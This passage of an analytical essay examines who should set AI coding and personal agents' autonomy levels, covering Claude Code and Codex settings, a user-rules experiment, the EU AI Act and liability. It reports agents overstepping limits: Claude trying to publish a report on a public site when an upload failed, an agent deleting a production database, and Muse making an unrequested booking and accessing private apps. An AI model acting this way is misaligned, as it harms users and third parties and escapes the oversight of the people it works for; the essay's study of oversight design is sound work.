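The totals are misleading because 80% of the manual actions were on production systems, compared with 10% of the reviewed actions. A provider could avoid much of this problem by assigning new users a starting mode at random. Some users would switch modes, but the two groups would begin with similar people and work.

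Actions and hours are both imperfect measures of exposure. One script can delete thousands of files and still count as a single action. Counting hours makes manual approval look safer if the total includes time the agent spends waiting for an answer, so only working time should count. Publishing results for both measures would show whether the choice changes the result.

A severity scale also needs a rule for damage that someone later repairs. PocketOS lost its production database, which would score at least 7 on Anthropic's scale, and then recovered it. Recording the initial damage and the eventual loss separately would be better than recording either alone, because the eventual loss leaves out the days of disruption and the initial damage is the same whether or not a company has good backups.

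Near misses should be counted separately from incidents. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, so no harm occurred, but it is still evidence of how the agent behaves when something obstructs it. If near misses rise while incidents stay level, the reviewer is probably blocking more dangerous actions because the agent is attempting more of them. Test error rates can't show this because they don't measure how often dangerous actions come up in real work.

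Reliably comparing the safety of two modes takes a lot of data. Suppose manual approval leads to one serious event per 100,000 actions and an automated reviewer halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a provider would need about 4.7 million actions in each mode on comparable work. It would then expect about 47 events under manual approval and 24 under the reviewer. Large providers can easily reach that number of actions, but a single team probably can't, so having had no serious events is weak evidence that a team has chosen the right mode.

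Agents that do other kinds of work will need different units, such as serious mistakes per 1,000 purchases or per 1,000 messages sent. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* reported Meta employees' complaints that Muse, the company's personal agent, had made a booking nobody requested and accessed private apps. A count designed for coding agents would miss both mistakes because neither deletes a file.

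## Who should set the level

Four parties can influence an agent's autonomy level. The provider sets the default, an administrator may change it for an organisation, the user can usually change it again, and a public authority can limit what any of them may choose. They know different things and face different risks, so they will sometimes disagree, for example about whether an agent should be allowed to delete old branches.

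### The provider

A provider sees agents' mistakes across all its customers, while a single developer might see one serious mistake in several years. The provider can use those mistakes to test a reviewer or redesign a prompt. No single customer could have discovered that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A provider can also act on what it learns within hours. For example, Anthropic can temporarily turn auto mode off from its own servers, and new sessions that would have used it then start in Manual mode.

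The provider knows much less when other companies build agents on its models. Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests to its public API into one session, and it may not see a human review that happens later in the customer's own system. It also can't know that a colleague still needs one of the old branches.

Providers have a commercial reason to prefer more autonomy. API customers pay for what they use, so an agent that works longer without stopping brings in more revenue. Anthropic concluded in a February study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". As one piece of evidence, it reported that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Those employees know the product unusually well, and a successful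 task can still involve a harmful step. The conclusion may be right, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

### The administrator

An administrator knows which servers hold customer data, whether the backups work, and where employees may send files. Anthropic and OpenAI let administrators give some of this knowledge to the automated reviewer. An example in OpenAI's *Managed configuration* lists a company's code repositories as trusted and tells the reviewer to treat uploads to unapproved file-sharing services as high risk. Claude Code accepts similar rules in ordinary language. Anthropic's example, "Never run terraform apply", refers to a command that changes live cloud infrastructure.

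Administrators can also protect employees from one another's choices. If one developer accepts a high risk that an agent will delete the wrong branch, everyone else who uses the same server is exposed to that risk too.

However, an administrator's choice can be too broad. Settings sent from Anthropic's web console apply to everyone in the organisation because the console can't yet target particular groups, according to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*. A designer and a database engineer would then start at the same level unless the company delivered the settings another way. Administrators also don't always choose a cautious level. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Many people who use agents have no administrator to set the level for them.

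### How settings override one another

When several people have configured the same setting, software needs an order of priority. Anthropic documents one for Claude Code, in which the built-in default applies only if nobody has chosen a value.

| Priority | Where the setting is | Who usually controls it |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Managed settings | The administrator |
| 2 | The command that starts the session | The user, for one session |
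| 3 | Local project settings | The user, in one project |
| 4 | Shared project settings | The project's team |
| 5 | User settings | The user, in every project |
| 6 | Built-in default | Anthropic |

If a developer has chosen Manual mode for all their work but the team's project file specifies plan mode, a session in that project starts in plan mode.

The starting mode doesn't completely follow this order. In a terminal, Claude Code checks the launch command before any settings file, and an administrator's default only determines the mode a session starts in. Anthropic notes that people can still switch to auto mode. To prevent that, the administrator has to remove the option with a separate setting, `disableAutoMode`. A company that changed only the default might wrongly believe it had banned auto mode.

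Permission rules from different levels combine instead of replacing one another. If an administrator forbids deleting branches from the server, a developer can't undo this by allowing the command in their own settings. A few settings can only make restrictions stricter. For example, developers can stop Claude Code from using auto mode's reviewer during planning even if their administrator would permit it.

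Shared project files need tighter limits because a developer may download a project from a stranger. These files can't start a session in auto or bypass mode. But according to Anthropic's documentation from September, if a project file sets auto mode, Claude Code ignores the setting and uses the built-in default, not the mode the developer saved for all their projects. On a plan where the built-in default is auto mode, a developer who had saved Manual mode would therefore start in auto mode.

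Codex separates limits from starting points more clearly. A requirement limits what anyone can choose, and if a user's settings conflict with it, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. A managed default sets the value at launch. Users can change it during a session, but the default returns the next time Codex starts, much as speed assistance turns back on each time a European car starts.

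Administrators can set requirements that forbid full access or make Codex ask before crossing the sandbox boundary. They can also require Auto-review, so employees cannot choose to answer those requests themselves. Requirements can differ by group, but Codex applies only the first group rule that matches a user. If that rule restricts file access and a later one restricts approvals, the user gets only the file access restriction.

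These limits work only if they reach the user's machine. If Codex has no valid saved copy of its cloud requirements and can't download a new one, it starts without them. Claude Code also starts without waiting for settings from the server, unless the administrator has turned on an option that makes it exit when the download fails. For a team that works on production systems, an agent that doesn't start is probably a smaller problem than one that runs without its limits.

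### How the August change treated different customers

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it gave some customers more say than others. It switched individual and Team subscribers after a week's notice, but left auto mode optional at first for Enterprise and API customers, "giving admins time to review the change". It promised to notify Enterprise administrators before switching them, and those who wanted the new default earlier could set it themselves.

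Leaving pinned defaults in place respected people who had made a choice, but any other subscriber who ignored the notice moved to auto mode, so silence counted as agreement.

There are good reasons to give large organisations more time. Their agents may reach systems that thousands of people depend on, and their administrators need to write rules for the reviewer, whereas an individual can return to Manual mode with one keystroke. But individuals also had the shortest notice and no one assigned to read it, and someone who runs a business alone can lose a production database too.

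Anthropic could have asked every user to agree before raising their autonomy level. The pension studies suggest that many would never have answered and would have stayed with manual approval. That would have left them less safe if they review prompts as poorly as the paid testers did, but it would have protected careful reviewers from a change they hadn't noticed. Whether silence should count as consent therefore depends partly on which default is safer, and Anthropic, which made the change, also produced most of the evidence on that question.

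### The user, and an experiment with user-written rules

Only the user knows what they meant by "old branches", and they are also the one the agent interrupts. People reasonably differ in how much risk they will accept with their own files and money. A standing rule seems like a good way to use this knowledge, because the user can decide in advance instead of in the middle of other work.

Yan tested this idea in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day that included sorting email, getting to the airport and tidying up travel plans. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

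Each person used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the person. In the third, they began by writing a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as checking the travel time to the airport, fell outside the rules and ran automatically.

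| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They blocked 14.5 points less than those with automated review, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The agent completed nearly all the necessary actions in every design. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

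Most people avoided making a final decision in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The next table shows what happened to the 245 overreach actions that the agent attempted under those rules.

| Rule | Attempts | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

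People with rules approved 67% of the overreach actions that their rules sent back to them, while people who were asked about every action approved only 40%. If the people with rules had also approved 40%, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the people who were asked about every action. The main problem was therefore that people with rules approved too much overreach when prompted, rather than that their "allow" rules let a few actions through.

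Yan couldn't determine why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that writing rules had already protected them, or that choosing "ask" meant they were open to the action. Some changed their minds after Yan asked everyone, before the simulated day, how an agent should handle several similar situations. In 56 cases, a person who had answered "never" later wrote a rule that led to a prompt, and people approved the action in 24 of those cases.

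Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the tasks didn't require it, but a person can decide on the spot that they want $12 travel insurance. Nearly everyone in all three designs let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would probably consider helpful. When that call is excluded, people asked to approve every action accepted only 32% of the remaining overreach, compared with 61% of what the rules sent back. Taste is a less convincing explanation for this difference because the rules didn't reliably bring the results closer to people's earlier preferences.

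The rules were also broad. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the unwanted insurance but also the ride to the airport. Breadth doesn't explain the choices about private information, though, because a "never" rule there would have blocked only overreach. People couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one that covers a single recipient, and a preview of the actions that an "ask" rule would bring back.

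The experiment has other limits. No real money or data was at risk, and people finished the whole study, including its questionnaires, in about 11 minutes on average. Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, but later recruited more people only for the design with rules. The result was similar among the people assigned at random, but only 16 of them used the design with rules.

The result also doesn't count against an automated reviewer that blocks actions itself. The model in the experiment referred all seven overreach actions to people, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the airport ride.

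Users who choose between whole modes might also get different results from users who write rules. But the experiment is good evidence that control over the settings doesn't automatically protect people. Participants reported feeling in control in all three designs, including the one that blocked the least overreach, so a provider can't use satisfaction surveys to show that its users are safe.

### Public authorities and Article 14

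Many of the people an agent can harm have no say in its settings. The customers who arrived to collect cars after an agent deleted PocketOS's database had no agreement with the companies that made the agent. A job applicant can't choose how closely an employer supervises the agent that reads their CV. Public authorities can protect these people, but they know little about any particular task and are slow to change their rules.

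The EU AI Act does this for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
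- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the article usually requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

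Most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command even though a permission prompt gave them the power to stop it. The number of prompts matters less than how a regulator interprets this result. The regulator could argue that oversight this weak isn't "effective", or could accept that the required controls exist.

The Act classifies systems mainly by use, not by autonomy level. According to the National Law Review, its stand-alone high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under Article 14, but one that buys groceries normally wouldn't, and neither would a coding agent that tidies up a software company's branches, even in bypass mode.

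Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk requirements were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that came into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a leasing industry group, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products. Some other parts of the Act already apply.

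Guidance from a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 covers a wider range of agents but isn't binding. It gives developers, the organisations that deploy agents, platform companies and open-source projects each primary responsibility for different controls, since none of them controls the whole system. This fits the way Claude Code and Codex combine settings, but it leaves open who decides when a provider wants a higher autonomy level than a customer would have chosen.

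### Certificates from a third party

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who proposed the five user roles, suggest that an outside body could issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The developer couldn't then exceed that level just because customers wanted fewer interruptions.

This would give a small customer an independent judgement that it couldn't afford to commission. It would also help an organisation whose agents deal with other companies' agents, since it can't inspect those agents' settings.

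Keeping certificates current would be difficult. Between March and December 2026, Anthropic changed the model behind auto mode's reviewer, many of its rules and some of the information it receives. Requiring a new assessment for each change could delay safety fixes as easily as risky new features, but without one, the certificate might no longer describe the deployed agent accurately.

A certificate would also set only a maximum level, so a provider could ship every agent with its maximum as the default, even to people who would be better off starting lower. An authority that wanted to protect those people would need a separate rule for the default.

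### The dispute over mandatory approval

Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It prefers rules that focus on whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene. Its main evidence is that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often, which it interprets as a shift to active monitoring.

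Anthropic sells the agent, and a law requiring approval of every action would make the product slower and less attractive. That commercial interest is a reason to examine the evidence closely, but not to reject it.

The evidence about interruptions is too weak to support the argument. Anthropic reported that people interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other common reasons included having enough help to continue alone and changing the requirements. None of the listed reasons was stopping a dangerous action. The list covers only about two-thirds of interruptions, so such cases may exist, but the overall interruption rate mostly reflects people steering the work.

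Anthropic also acknowledges that people can test and review software before release, but that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. Monitoring experienced programmers therefore provides little evidence about hiring or credit decisions, where Article 14 will apply.

Yan's experiment offers some support for mandatory approval. Participants who had to review every action blocked the largest share of overreach. But they still let about 40% of it through, even though they had only 18 prompts to answer and seven of those involved overreach. A developer who sees hundreds of prompts, almost all harmless, would probably do worse.

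Anthropic's objection is therefore convincing against a rule that covers every action, but much less so against a narrower rule, such as one requiring a person's approval before an agent sends a rejection letter to a job applicant. Instead of prescribing approval prompts, a law could require providers to publish serious incidents by mode, which would let outsiders check Anthropic's claims.

### Whether the person who chooses should bear the loss

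A party that sets the autonomy level but pays for none of the damage may set it too high. A higher default might earn a provider an extra $3 per customer each month and save each customer $10 worth of time. The total benefit would be $13, so the change is worthwhile only if it adds less than $13 in expected losses.

| Added losses per customer | Worthwhile overall? | Provider pays none of the losses | Provider pays all of them |
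|---:|---|---|---|
| $8 | Yes | Raises the level | Keeps it low |
| $20 | No | Raises the level | Keeps it low |

With no liability, the provider raises the level in both cases because it gains $3 either way. With full liability, it keeps the level low in both cases because its $3 gain is less than the losses. A fully liable provider would make the right choice each time if it could also charge customers for the $10 they save. Full liability can make agents too cautious if providers can't charge for the benefits.

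Making customers pay wouldn't solve the problem either. They would consider their own losses, but might ignore those of a colleague, a supplier or someone waiting for a rental car.

The rules would also need to avoid rewarding useless prompts. If pressing "approve" made the user responsible for everything that followed, a provider could reduce its legal risk by showing more prompts, even if it knew people had stopped reading them. US regulators rejected similar reasoning in the Autopilot case, where drivers had a duty to watch the road but Tesla still had to fix the system.

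It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The provider would be responsible for losses caused by its built-in default, or by a sandbox or reviewer that didn't work as promised. An administrator's organisation would be responsible if it removed a protection or required employees to use an automated reviewer. Users would bear their own losses if they knowingly turned off the checks or clearly asked for the action that caused the damage. Third parties could claim from the organisation that used the agent, which could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible for the setting.

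Under this approach, an individual subscriber who ignored the notice in August 2026 wouldn't have meaningfully chosen auto mode, so Anthropic would remain responsible for the level. Someone who had pinned auto mode before the change would have chosen it themselves. To tell these cases apart, a court would need a record of which mode was running and who had set it.

Insurance could spread the cost of rare but serious mistakes and reward organisations that choose safer settings. The guidance from the Singapore meeting supports developing both insurance and liability rules for agents, but describes the methods for pricing failures and assigning responsibility as being at an early stage. To charge different premiums for manual approval and auto mode, an insurer would need to know how often each leads to a serious loss on comparable work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published those rates.
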